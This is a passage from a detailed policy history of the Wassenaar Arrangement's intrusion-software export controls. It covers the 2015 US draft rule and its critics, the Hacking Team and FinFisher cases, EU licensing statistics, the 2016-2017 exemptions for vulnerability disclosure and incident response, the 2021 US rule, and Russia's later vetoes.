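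The joint submission came from Anderson, Access, the Center for Democracy & Technology, EFF, Human Rights Watch and New America's Open Technology Institute. They supported controls on spyware, and their case grew stronger in July 2015, while the comment period was still open, when a hacker leaked Hacking Team's internal documents. The company's customers included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

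The leaked emails between Hacking Team and the brokers who sold it exploits also weakened the idea that officials could tell research from the arms trade by its technical content. Anderson and the five groups found that the brokers supplied substantially the same information as an ordinary report of a serious flaw, but to a different kind of buyer and under a different kind of contract. They therefore asked BIS to control the know-how only when it went to government users, or for military or law enforcement purposes. They also asked it to restore the retail exemption, grant broad licences for defensive tools sold to private customers, and delete the references to rootkits and zero-days.

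In some ways the groups wanted stricter rules than BIS had drafted. They objected to favourable treatment for allied governments and wanted BIS to refuse licences by default for any customer with a record of human rights abuse. They also wanted applicants to submit their sales material, since companies that sell to police and intelligence agencies advertise differently from companies that sell to network administrators. They acknowledged that their own test, which was aimed at government users, might stop researchers from reporting flaws to national computer emergency teams, because those teams are often government bodies. Some governments can also compel the teams to pass the reports on to their intelligence agencies.

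Netragard, a broker that had dealt with Hacking Team, said after the leak that the zero-day trade "needs to be thoughtfully regulated". Privacy International also supported controls on well-defined surveillance products, with explicit protection for research, and wanted officials to consider the developer's intent.

The submissions differed on whether BIS could solve the problem alone. Google thought the Wassenaar text was at fault. The joint submission's signatories believed that BIS could address their concerns without changing the wording the United States had accepted, and asked for a second draft. Bratus's sandbox example supports Google's view, because the phrase that covered sandboxes came from Wassenaar. BIS could have created a licence exception for them, but it could not have excluded them from the entry without departing from the agreed text.

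### The evidence of a chilling effect

The draft never took effect, so the warnings from Google, Arce and Bratus were never tested. As evidence of actual harm to research, the critics pointed to countries that already applied the 2013 text.

The best-known case was in Japan. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money by breaking into popular products. HP bought the flaws on the spot and reported them to the manufacturers. In September 2015 it emerged that HP would not run the mobile version in Tokyo that November. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference that hosted the contest, announced the news to a security mailing list as the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*). He decided to go ahead with a smaller contest.

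HP confirmed the reason in a statement to Ars Technica, citing the difficulty of obtaining licences in real time in Wassenaar countries. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager at HP, told Threatpost that the problem was moving research from the contestant to HP and then to the manufacturer during the contest. The cause was Japan's rules, which were already in force, not the US draft.

The evidence for other parts of the story is weaker. Ruiu said that HP had spent more than a million dollars on legal research. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine repeated the figure as fact in *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015), but Timpe would not confirm it. Some people on Twitter suspected that HP's plan to sell TippingPoint, the division behind the contest, mattered more than export law. HP may also have read the controls too broadly. Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015) reports that earlier that year the organisers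 had warned contestants that exploits were "export controlled items" and advised them to consult lawyers. The 2013 text did not control exploits, though it might have controlled the explanations that came with them. The press learned of the warning through the head of Vupen, an exploit seller that also insisted the rules covered exploits.

By the autumn of 2017 the contest was back in Tokyo under a new owner (Zero Day Initiative, *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*, 2017). The Wassenaar members had not yet adopted their exemption for vulnerability disclosure, so a company could run such a contest under the old text once it had worked out how to comply.

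The documented harm therefore consists of one sponsor's withdrawal from one contest, an unconfirmed legal bill and some cautious advice to contestants. This is much less than the critics predicted, but it probably understates the effect, because a researcher who decides not to send a report abroad usually leaves no public record of the decision.

### Why other countries saw less protest

The controls also drew protest outside the United States. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, raised concerns about them in January 2015, and Bratus and colleagues had published criticism of the Wassenaar definitions ten months before the US draft. But no other member's version attracted nearly as many comments as the 264 on the US draft.

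Part of the explanation is that the American version was stricter. Companies elsewhere kept the retail exemption, and few other members treat a conversation with a foreign colleague as an export. EU companies can send most dual-use items to another member state without a licence, and the standing EU authorisation covers most exports to close partners such as the United States. A German security company with offices in Paris and New York would have had to file far fewer licence applications than an American company with the same offices.

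Ruohonen and Kimppa stress that members have discretion over how to apply the list, and HP's experience shows that this matters too. Canada and Japan had accepted the same text, but Ruiu and Timpe both found Canada's version of the rules much clearer. HP sponsored the contest in Vancouver in March 2015 and planned to return there the next spring.

The other likely reason is procedural. The European Commission added the entries to its list through a delegated act, without asking security researchers to comment on a draft rule or answer a list of questions. BIS asked companies directly whether the rule would harm their legitimate vulnerability research. Many of them first had to think about the controls when they saw that question, and they answered it. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed, and Europe may have been quiet only because nobody had asked, so the quiet is poor evidence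 that the text worked well there.

### Congress and the decision to renegotiate

By September 2015, researchers and lawyers were expecting a second US draft. In October, Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, faced a February deadline for any US proposal to change the Wassenaar text, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2015). A proposal had to be ready by then to get on the group's 2016 agenda. If it came much later, the matter could drag on into 2017.

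On January 12, 2016, subcommittees of the House Oversight and Homeland Security committees questioned officials from the Commerce, State and Homeland Security departments, along with representatives of Symantec, VMware, Microsoft and a technology trade association. All eight witnesses agreed that the controls needed significant changes, according to *Industry Continues Push for Major Overhaul of Proposed Rule* by CompTIA, another trade association, which had filed a comment against the draft. Ann Ganzer, whose State Department office dealt with conventional arms, said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", in testimony quoted by Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). The United States could have vetoed the entries in 2013, but it agreed to them before consulting the people they would affect.

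On 1 March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups in a letter that the United States had proposed eliminating Wassenaar's control on technology for developing intrusion software (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). She promised further talks, at home and at Wassenaar, about the remaining controls on the tools that deliver and command such software. She also warned that all 41 members would have to approve any change and that she could not predict the result (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2016).

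Her proposal would have solved two of the Boston consultant's problems, the conversation with her Indian colleague and the unpublished write-up. It would not have helped the consultant send her exploit generator to the manufacturer, or freed malware sandboxes from the controls. In the end the members kept the technology entry and wrote exemptions into it. While they were negotiating, in February 2017, seven members of the House from both parties urged the new Trump administration to keep pressing for changes, in a letter that the software industry group BSA (2017) welcomed.

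### Withdrawn or left unfinished?

Sources disagree about what happened to the draft. Threatpost reported that it was "scrapped" in July 2015, and the hearing notice said that BIS had "retracted" it. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote more cautiously, in *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*, that BIS had suspended implementation.

BIS appears never to have formally withdrawn the 2015 proposal. It had no pressing need to, since a proposed rule binds nobody until the agency makes it final. A day after the January 2016 hearing, Export Law Blog's *BIS Still Mulling Over Cybersecurity Export Rules* (2016) still treated the rule as an open question, which would make little sense if BIS had scrapped it six months earlier. The lawyer David Hall (2016), in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, read Pritzker's letter as rejecting the controls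 "at least for now". When BIS issued an interim rule in October 2021 and revised it in May 2022, it presented the 2015 proposal as an earlier stage of the same work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) recalled receiving almost 300 comments and consulting the security community at length.

The delay also affected the Wassenaar control on internet surveillance systems, which few people had opposed. BIS had put it in the same draft as the intrusion software control, so the United States adopted neither until 2021. In the meantime, European governments were deciding export license applications under both.

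## What the controls did to the spyware trade in Europe

The European Commission made the 2013 entries EU law through Delegated Regulation 1382/2014, dated 22 October 2014. They applied directly in every member state from the end of that year, nearly seven years before the United States adopted them.

Much of the evidence behind the controls concerned two vendors, Hacking Team in Milan and FinFisher, which operated from Munich. Hacking Team obtained an export licence and later lost it, while prosecutors say FinFisher never applied for one.

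### Hacking Team's licence for 46 countries

In March 2014, Privacy International wrote to the Italian export authorities about Hacking Team. It cited evidence from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's products. The EU's export control list did not yet cover spyware, so it asked the authorities to impose a catch-all control, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*.

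On 3 April 2015, three months after the new entries took effect, Italy's Ministry of Economic Development gave Hacking Team a global licence to sell its spyware, Galileo, in 46 countries without asking again. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked* lists the countries, which included Canada, Japan and Switzerland but also Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

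Hacking Team's documents were leaked in July 2015. In early 2016 Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, was tortured and murdered in Cairo, which badly damaged Italy's relations with Egypt. By 6 April the ministry had revoked the company's global licence, which still had two years to run. It cited "changed political circumstances" in several markets but did not name them, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*.

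Hacking Team could still sell outside the EU, but it had to apply for each country separately. Its spokesman, Eric Rabe, said it expected to get approvals (*Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed*, 2016).

The ministry could withdraw its permission without passing a law or proving a crime, which is the main advantage of a licensing system. But it had granted the licence a year after Privacy International told it where the spyware had been found. The software was the same in April 2016 as in April 2015, but the leak and the murder had made the sales politically embarrassing. Because Galileo was listed, Hacking Team needed permission to sell it to Egypt, but Italy alone decided whether to grant it.

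### FinFisher and the Bulgarian seller

Munich's public prosecutor accuses FinFisher's managers of selling spyware outside the EU without ever having "even applied for" a licence, according to the unofficial translation in Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023). The trade journal WorldECR (2023) reports the prosecutor's allegation that the managers wanted to keep customers in countries that the EU's standing authorisation for close partners does not cover. They allegedly put the paperwork for these sales through a company in Bulgaria to hide Munich's involvement, while still running the whole business from Munich.

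At the end of January 2015, about a month after the new entries took effect, the group allegedly signed a €5.04 million contract to supply the Turkish secret services with monitoring software, hardware, technical support and training. The contract named the Bulgarian company as the seller. According to The Local, the prosecutors told reporters that neither Germany nor Bulgaria had licensed the export. In 2017 a fake website offered FinSpy as a download to members of a Turkish opposition movement.

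A German company can send spyware to Bulgaria without a licence, because the EU has never put the 2013 entries in the separate annex of items that need one even between member states. An intermediary in another member state could therefore explain why the German licensing office was receiving no applications. Bulgaria was still an odd choice for avoiding export controls, since it belongs to both the EU and the Wassenaar Arrangement, and a Bulgarian company needs a Bulgarian licence to export spyware outside the EU.

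Reporters Without Borders, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) and two other organisations filed a criminal complaint about the spyware company FinFisher on 5 July 2019. In October 2020 customs investigators searched 15 homes and offices in Germany and abroad, according to DW's *German police raid spyware firm properties* (2020). The authorities also seized the accounts of the companies under investigation. FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in March 2022, and prosecutors charged four of its managers on 3 May 2023, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023). The investigators needed help from Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania, according to *Germany* (2023) by the law firm Duane Morris.

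These are a prosecutor's allegations, not a court's findings. Elaman, another company in the group, has said it never sold FinFisher's software in Turkey.

If the prosecutors are right, the managers evaded the controls with little more than another company's name on a contract. It took prosecutors more than eight years to bring charges. The licensing system did not expose the alleged evasion, because officials had no application to review. But the managers were charged with exporting a controlled item without a licence, so the case depended on the software being on a control list. The seizure of the accounts also put FinFisher out of business before any trial.

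In the summer of 2015, Germany began requiring licences for technical support of surveillance tools that a company had already exported, which lets officials intervene after a sale as well as before it. The EU's regulation has no equivalent requirement.

### What the licensing figures can and cannot tell

The EU has published figures on these exports for each year since 2015. Bromley and Maletta compiled the 2015 to 2022 figures in the SIPRI policy paper *Export Controls and Spyware* (2025). The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The totals up to 2022 are sums of the separate categories, including the phone interception equipment that Wassenaar listed in 2012.

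| Year | Licences, all cyber-surveillance items | Of these, tools for intrusion software | Refusals, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 115 | 7 | not available |
| 2016 | 139 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 192 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 160 | 13 | not available |
| 2019 | 44 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 37 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 115 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 288 (applications) | 20 (applications) | 37 |
| 2023 | 330 | not available | 20 |
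| 2024 | 293 | 18 (applications) | 13 |

Authorities at times refused a large share of exports. In 2017 they refused 13 exports of tools for intrusion software and licensed 16. In 2019 they refused 81 exports of cyber-surveillance items and licensed 44. By 2024 refusals had fallen to about 4 per cent of decisions. The entry on intrusion software caused most of the argument, but it accounted for only 18 of the 320 applications in 2024, while telecommunications interception systems accounted for 233.

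Refusals may have fallen because exporters learned not to apply for customers whom officials would reject, or because officials became more lenient, and the numbers can't distinguish the two. The counts also treat a single sale and a global licence alike. If Italy reported Hacking Team's licence for 46 countries, it is one of the seven in the 2015 row.

The Commission does not publish the names of exporters or buyers, so nobody outside government can tell how many of the licences for intrusion software were for spyware. Bromley and Maletta see signs that some governments also apply the entry to advanced penetration-testing tools and exploits. Only 14 member states supplied data on cyber-surveillance exports for 2022. A sale made without a licence, like the one alleged in Munich, would not appear in the data. The series begins in 2015, so it does not cover the trade before the controls.

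In 2019, Wassenaar added to its control list certain digital forensics tools, which police use to extract data from seized phones. *Dual-use goods*, Mulassano's article in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that EU companies made no applications to export these tools in 2024. Yet Bromley and Maletta count at least 15 companies in the EU that make them. They suggest that some products may fall below the list's technical thresholds and so not need an export licence.

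### A catch-all for unlisted surveillance tools

Members of the European Parliament and campaign groups argued for years that the Wassenaar entries left gaps and that member states applied them inconsistently. Regulation 2021/821, which replaced the EU's dual-use rules in September 2021, addresses the gaps through Article 5, a catch-all control on "cyber-surveillance items". The regulation defines these as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

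Suppose a company sells a tool that copies data from phones but cannot get past a lock screen. The tool is not on the control list, because the 2019 entry covers only tools that also defeat a phone's access controls. A police force in a country that jails opposition politicians orders it. If the licensing office believes the police may use the tool for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, it can require the company to get a licence. If the company finds such a risk through its own checks, it must tell the office, which then decides whether to require a licence.

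EU legislators kept the list, but with Article 5 they accepted that technical thresholds would always miss some tools a repressive government could use. Anderson had advised licensing officers to look at a product's customers and advertising as well as its features, and Article 5, a catch-all, gives them a legal reason to do so. The article still relies on the undefined phrase "specially designed", and the word "covert" excludes facial recognition cameras in public places. The Commission had proposed controls on biometric tools, but industry and some member states resisted.

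Governments have made little use of the new power. As of September 2025, Bromley and Maletta had found no reports of an authority telling an exporter that it needed a licence, or of a company coming forward. The article also lets member states require licences for unlisted items under national law, but only five had done so by October 2024. That month the Commission published guidelines for exporters, including warning signs to look for in a sale. FinFisher's managers, as the prosecutors describe them, seem unlikely to have reported their own customer.

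Neither the control list nor the catch-all provision makes clear whether a vendor is exporting spyware when it hosts the program on its own servers and lets a foreign customer log in. Bromley and Maletta say some vendors already appear to work this way. The Commission and the member states are preparing common guidelines, which should cover cloud computing.

Kim (2021) compared the EU's plans for export control reform with reforms in the United States and China. Kim found that all three were moving away from the Wassenaar terms and from one another, and concluded that the Arrangement mattered less as a result. The EU was giving more weight to human rights, while security and commercial rivalry shaped the American and Chinese laws. Kim wrote before the EU adopted its regulation, but the regulation's catch-all supports the finding about the EU. The EU has since also begun to list items on which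 the export control regimes could not agree.

### NSO Group and producers outside the Arrangement

Bromley and Maletta found 43 companies making spyware in 18 countries in August 2025. Israel had 11, Italy nine and India five. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, and its best-known vendor, NSO Group, makes Pegasus. From 2021 journalists reported that governments, including some European democracies, had used Pegasus against reporters and political opponents. European export controls could not prevent this, because they restrict only what leaves the EU, and Pegasus was being imported.

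NSO still needed export licences from Israel's Ministry of Defence. Israel copies the Wassenaar dual-use list into its own control list. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, then NSO's owner, claimed that the group also held licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied this.

The strongest outside pressure on NSO came from the United States. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli vendor, on its Entity List, which requires a licence for exports to listed companies. The United States did not need Israel's consent or a new Wassenaar entry to do this. According to Bromley and Maletta, observers widely credit the American measures, helped by limits on government purchases of spyware and by visa restrictions, with a significant effect on the targeted companies. In May 2025 the US government reportedly decided to keep NSO on the list.

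### Leverage or displacement

Researchers disagree about how much the controls have achieved. SIPRI credits export controls with "notable results in preventing or prosecuting unlicensed transfers", but says that coverage and application are uneven. An article published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research group, says that national implementation of the surveillance controls "has not been particularly successful" and points to opposition from technology companies and some governments.

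The revoked licence, the FinFisher charges and the refusals in the table support SIPRI's view, since all of them depended on a legal requirement to seek permission. But in many countries an exporter can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show a risk that the product would have contributed to a serious abuse. That is harder with spyware than with weapons, because the link between the product and the abuse is less direct. Switzerland dealt with this in 2015 by instructing officials to refuse a permit if they have reason to believe that the recipient will use the goods for repression. The EU widened its criteria in April 2025, and a clear risk that a product will "facilitate" internal repression is now a reason to refuse.

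The main evidence that controls push companies abroad is FinFisher, which reportedly moved its work on spyware to offices in countries outside the Arrangement. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich prosecutor's account, in which the managers ran everything from Germany. Other companies in the field stayed and tried to comply. A European maker of network surveillance systems told SIPRI's researchers that being subject to export controls had advantages, including possibly more political and economic support from its government. Italy still had nine spyware companies ten years after the entries took effect.

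Bromley and Maletta's figures also suggest that few vendors are now beyond the reach of the Wassenaar list. Of the 43 spyware companies, 25 are in member states and 16 are in Israel, Cyprus, North Macedonia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have all copied the list into their own law. The other two are in China. The count probably misses some Chinese and Russian companies because public information about them is scarce, and countries that have copied the list may not enforce it. Still, a vendor that wants looser controls has less to gain from leaving the control system than from finding a more lenient licensing office within it.

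Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, had companies in Greece and Ireland. In 2023 the United States put both on its Entity List, together with the related Cytrox companies in Hungary and North Macedonia. According to the New York Times, the Greek government had already admitted that it licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar.

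## The 2016–2017 rewriting and the US rule of 2021

By January 2016 the US Commerce Department had accepted that part of the problem lay in the text the members had agreed in Vienna. At a House hearing that month Wolf, the department's export control chief, said the controls might be far broader than the department and its advisory committees had first understood. He was most worried about the entry on technology for developing intrusion software, which he thought could significantly harm the cybersecurity work of government and industry. Redrafting the US rule could not have changed that entry for the other members, so the United States asked them to reopen it.

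### Practitioners in the delegation

This time the United States brought two security practitioners to the talks. Katie Moussouris, a leading expert on vulnerability disclosure, ran Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland was a security executive at VMware. They attended the technical working group's meetings from June 2016 as experts and did not represent any US government department. Moussouris gave her own account in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, and she returned to this history in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models.

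They also had support at home. Jim Langevin, a Democratic congressman from Rhode Island, and 124 other members of the House had written to the national security adviser, Susan Rice, about the controls.

### What the 2016 plenary accepted and refused

The members met in Vienna from 6 to 8 December 2016 and refused the main American request, which was to delete the technology entry. They did agree to change the entries on equipment and software, 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. These had covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, and the new wording was "generation, command and control, or delivery".

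Command and control is the security industry's term for the channel through which an attacker gives orders to malware and collects what it has stolen. The old verbs covered much more. For example, a malware sandbox "operates" intrusion software, as Sergey Bratus complained in 2015. The new wording probably doesn't cover sandboxes, because they don't command the malware on anyone's behalf. It still covers FinFisher's console, which police staff used to direct the spyware.

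Abdollah (2016) reported in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* that Moussouris told the Associated Press the change confined the rule to attackers' code and spared ordinary defensive tools. This overstated the change, because "generation" stayed in the text and the rule still covered programs that write exploits. John King, a British export control official, went through the new wording in a briefing in July 2017. His slides, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), give penetration-testing software and commercial malware toolkits for the police as examples of controlled items. They list open-source testing software, malware samples and bug bounty reports as examples of items that are not controlled. The members wrote an exemption for bug reports five months after the briefing.

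The Wassenaar Arrangement's official table of changes lists the change under 2016, but it is often misdated. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck 2018) counts it among the revisions of December 2017, and the US Commerce Department later did the same.

In *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*, Representative Jim Langevin said the clarification was needed but "simply insufficient". He asked the incoming Trump administration to try again and to hold off on any US rule in the meantime. Ambassador Hannu Kyröläinen of Finland, who chaired the plenary, did not mention intrusion software in his public summary.

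### Why every state had to agree

Kyröläinen's summary, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2016 Outcomes* (2016), lists the 41 states whose consent the change needed, including both Russia and Ukraine. Any of them could have kept the 2013 wording by withholding agreement, without having to persuade the others, whether because it liked the wording or because it wanted something else in return.

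It is not publicly known who objected in 2016. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports that some people blamed the EU, whose member states made up more than half of the group. The article suggests that Europe's motives were political and America's economic. This is speculation, though it fits the fact that the controls began as British and French proposals after the spyware scandals. There was also a respectable reason to refuse to delete the technology entry. Deletion would have removed the controls on bug reports, but it would also have let spyware companies sell their unpublished know-how for writing malware to any government.

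Meanwhile the 2013 text stayed in force nearly everywhere else. Moussouris wrote that every member except the United States had already put the controls into national law. Privacy International (2017) complained in February that regulators' separate attempts to reassure researchers had failed and left a "piecemeal fabric of interpretations".

### What the 2017 plenary changed

The members reached agreement on 6 December 2017. They kept the technology entry but exempted two activities from it. They also excluded ordinary software updates from the software entry. The table compares the 2013 wording with the wording after both rounds.

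| Subject | 2013 text | Text after December 2017 | Year changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software (4.A.5, 4.D.4) | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software | 2016 |
| Software updates (4.D.4) | No exclusion | Excludes software limited to providing updates that the owner or administrator authorises, if the result is neither intrusion software nor a 4.D.4 tool | 2017 |
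| Technology (4.E.1.a, 4.E.1.c) | Covers know-how for the tools and for developing intrusion software | Same coverage, but "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" are exempt, and authorities may still check compliance | 2017 |
| Definition of intrusion software | Evades monitoring or defeats protections, and takes or changes data or diverts a program | Unchanged | – |

An update service resembles a spyware delivery system because it sends code to other people's machines and alters the programs there, sometimes while they are running. The update note's two conditions separate such services from FinFly ISP, the FinFisher machine that slipped spyware into downloads, because the owner of a target's phone never authorised the delivery and the result was spyware. The second condition also stops a company from selling a harmless program and turning it into spyware with the next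 update.

The technology exemption was harder to get because it depends on what the sender is doing rather than on what the document contains. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris called this an "end-use decontrol" and said that arms control officials dislike the method because it is easy to get around. The same document on defeating a phone's protections can help the manufacturer fix them or a spyware company attack the phone. The American negotiators won the argument with technical examples of how much ordinary work the entry covered. One was WannaCry, the ransomware worm that spread worldwide in May 2017, when defenders in many countries were sharing the attackers' technology with one another. Moussouris argued that such incidents were frequent enough to overwhelm any licensing system.

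Persuading the other members to accept the principle took much less time than defining it. Moussouris estimated that the definitions were 90 per cent of the work, over 18 months. Members disagreed even on whether "technology" included software and, if so, whether that meant source code, compiled code or both.

The US rule, the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021), later copied the agreed definitions of vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying, reporting or communicating a vulnerability to those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about an incident with those responsible for remediation, to address the incident.

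Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, as Collin Anderson and five rights groups had suggested in 2015. But their proposal would have controlled know-how only if it was meant for government, military or police use, whereas the Wassenaar members kept controls on everything except information that goes to the people doing the repair.

### A bug report under the new text

Under the 2017 text, the researcher in Berlin who emails a phone maker in California about a flaw is no longer affected by the dispute over whether she needs a licence. The technology entry does not apply because she is writing to the company responsible for the fix so that it can make one. She can keep the report secret forever if that is safer for the phones' owners.

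The researcher also does not have to know who opens the email. Four members of Congress had warned in 2015 that researchers often send reports to anonymous addresses set up to receive them, so they cannot tell which foreign nationals will read them. The exemption covers organisations as well as individuals and does not mention nationality. She could also report through a national computer emergency team, or through a company like the one that ran the Pwn2Own contest, because they coordinate repairs. The transfers that kept Hewlett-Packard away from Tokyo in 2015 now look exempt.

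Her other exchanges are less clearly exempt. If she asks a friend in Zurich to help make the exploit reliable before she reports the flaw, she is sending her notes to someone who has no responsibility for fixing it. A lenient official might treat this as part of identifying the vulnerability, but a strict one could still ask for a licence. If she sells the notes to a broker who supplies intelligence agencies, the exemption does not apply. If the phone maker asks for the program she wrote to generate variations of the exploit, sending it is not exempt either, because the program is software controlled under 4.D.4 and the exemption applies only to the technology entry.

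### A malware emergency under the new text

Suppose a worm is encrypting files in a hospital in Lyon and has also reached hospitals in Seoul. A French analyst is working with the Korean response team.

- She can send a copy of the worm without a licence, as she could under the 2013 text.
- Her notes on how the worm spreads and hides from antivirus programs arguably were controlled technology. They are now incident response, and she can send them at once.
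- She also has a copy of the program that the criminals used to direct the worm, taken from a server that the police seized. This is command and control software, so it still falls under 4.D.4, and a strict reading requires a licence to send it to Seoul.
- If the Koreans write a program that uses the worm's own channel to order it to stop, that is specially designed for command and control too. The exclusion for updates would not cover it on machines whose owners have not given permission.

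The last two items matter because the benefits of the change have been described more broadly than the text supports. In The Hill, Moussouris wrote that the old wording obstructed, for example, the sharing of command and control software during the takedown of a botnet, a network of infected computers, and then described such cross-border sharing as exempt. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) described the same worry and welcomed the change. The text exempts an explanation of how the botnet works but not the botnet's control program. A country that counts source code as technology might exempt some of that program. Britain may also have since reduced the problem, as the UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) appears to extend incident response beyond "necessary information".

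These transfers need no advance approval. The sender decides whether the exemption applies, and the second note to the technology entry preserves the authorities' right to check afterwards. The exemption is therefore fast enough for an emergency, but an exporter acting in bad faith can also claim it, and officials would learn of the claim only if they checked.

### What remained unsolved

Symantec's director of government affairs, Bill Wright, told CyberScoop that the changes dealt with "some of the most egregious impacts" of the controls. He still saw the underlying fault as the "vast over-breadth" of the definition of intrusion software, which the members had not changed. Bratus and his colleagues had made the same objection in 2014.

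Hinck also pointed out that the exemptions cover only vulnerability disclosure and incident response, while many legitimate security tools have other uses, such as routine tests of a company's own network. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 had warned after the 2016 meeting that a multinational might need a licence to send penetration-testing software from one subsidiary to another. The 2017 notes do not address this. They also do not clearly cover paid training courses or research between colleagues in different countries who have not yet found a flaw to report.

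Hinck also noted that the members had not explained how the exemptions applied to particular kinds of items, and that the human rights groups that had joined industry in opposing the 2015 draft might not be satisfied. The United States could now write a new rule or return to Vienna to seek a narrower definition. To seek a narrower definition, it had to submit a proposal by March 2018 for that year's talks.

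### The US rule of October 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its rule on 21 October 2021, almost four years after the second plenary. This was an interim final rule, which takes effect without a further draft but still invites comments. BIS first planned for it to take effect on 19 January 2022. A week before that date, BIS postponed the rule to 7 March and said it might modify it, according to International Trade Insights (2022).

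The 2021 rule copied the Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, including the 2017 notes, and added the surveillance entry that BIS had held back with them. The licence requirement still formally applied to every country except Canada, as in the 2015 draft, but BIS dropped its presumption of refusing any item with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. Security tools that contain controlled encryption now generally stay under the encryption entries and keep the licence exceptions that the 2015 draft would have taken away.

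Most other exports go out under a new exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which covers sales to most of the world and requires no filing with BIS. It is closed to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, and to government users in a longer list that includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with narrow exemptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Private buyers in China, Russia and other countries of the highest concern can receive items under ACE only in certain cases, such as when the buyer is a US subsidiary, a bank or a hospital, or when the purpose is vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters cannot use ACE if they have reason to know that the item will be used to break into a system without permission. The consultant in Boston could now build an exploit with her Indian colleague, and send her exploit generator to the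 South Korean manufacturer, without applying for a licence. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) nevertheless warned that ACE's restrictions and exemptions were complex enough to discourage legitimate work, because a company that misjudges them is liable.

BIS expected the 2021 rule to produce 170 extra licence applications a year, with 84 hours of paperwork in total. Google had predicted thousands or tens of thousands of applications under the 2015 draft. The two estimates cover different rules, and BIS's is rough. BIS took 120 of the 170 from records of shipments under existing entries. It had no data for the intrusion software entries, so it derived the other 50 from the value of all US exports of telecommunications and computer services, using several assumed percentages. It did not count the emails and conversations between engineers that had worried Google. Even so, the exemption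 for disclosure and the new exception remove most of the transactions behind Google's estimate.

### How long the correction took

| Event | Date | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Members adopt the entries | December 2013 | – |
| "Command and control" replaces the wider wording | December 2016 | 3 years |
| Members exempt disclosure and incident response | December 2017 | 4 years |
| United States publishes its rule | October 2021 | 7 years 10 months |
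| US rule takes effect | March 2022 | 8 years 3 months |

The need for consensus explains only part of the delay. More than two of the first four years passed before the United States proposed a change, and it took much of that time to discover, through the 2015 draft, that the text needed one. The exemptions followed less than two years after the American proposal of early 2016, despite one failed attempt. The longest single delay came afterwards, when BIS took nearly four years to apply the agreed text, which no other government was still holding up.

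## Russia's veto and the controls adopted without consensus

Russia could have blocked the intrusion software controls in December 2013 and the changes to them in 2016 and 2017, but it consented each time. The EU and the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia over Crimea before those changes, so bad relations alone did not prevent agreement. Western officials say that Russia has vetoed new entries for emerging technologies since it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, in February 2022. Many of the other members have responded by controlling such technologies, including quantum computers and advanced chips, without Russia's consent.

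### How good the evidence is

The public accounts of the veto agree but give little detail. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of developments in 2025, blames "a Russian veto" for the failure of several additions to the list. *EU updates dual-use control list*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, dates the vetoes to the invasion. In May 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, spoke of controls whose "formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*.

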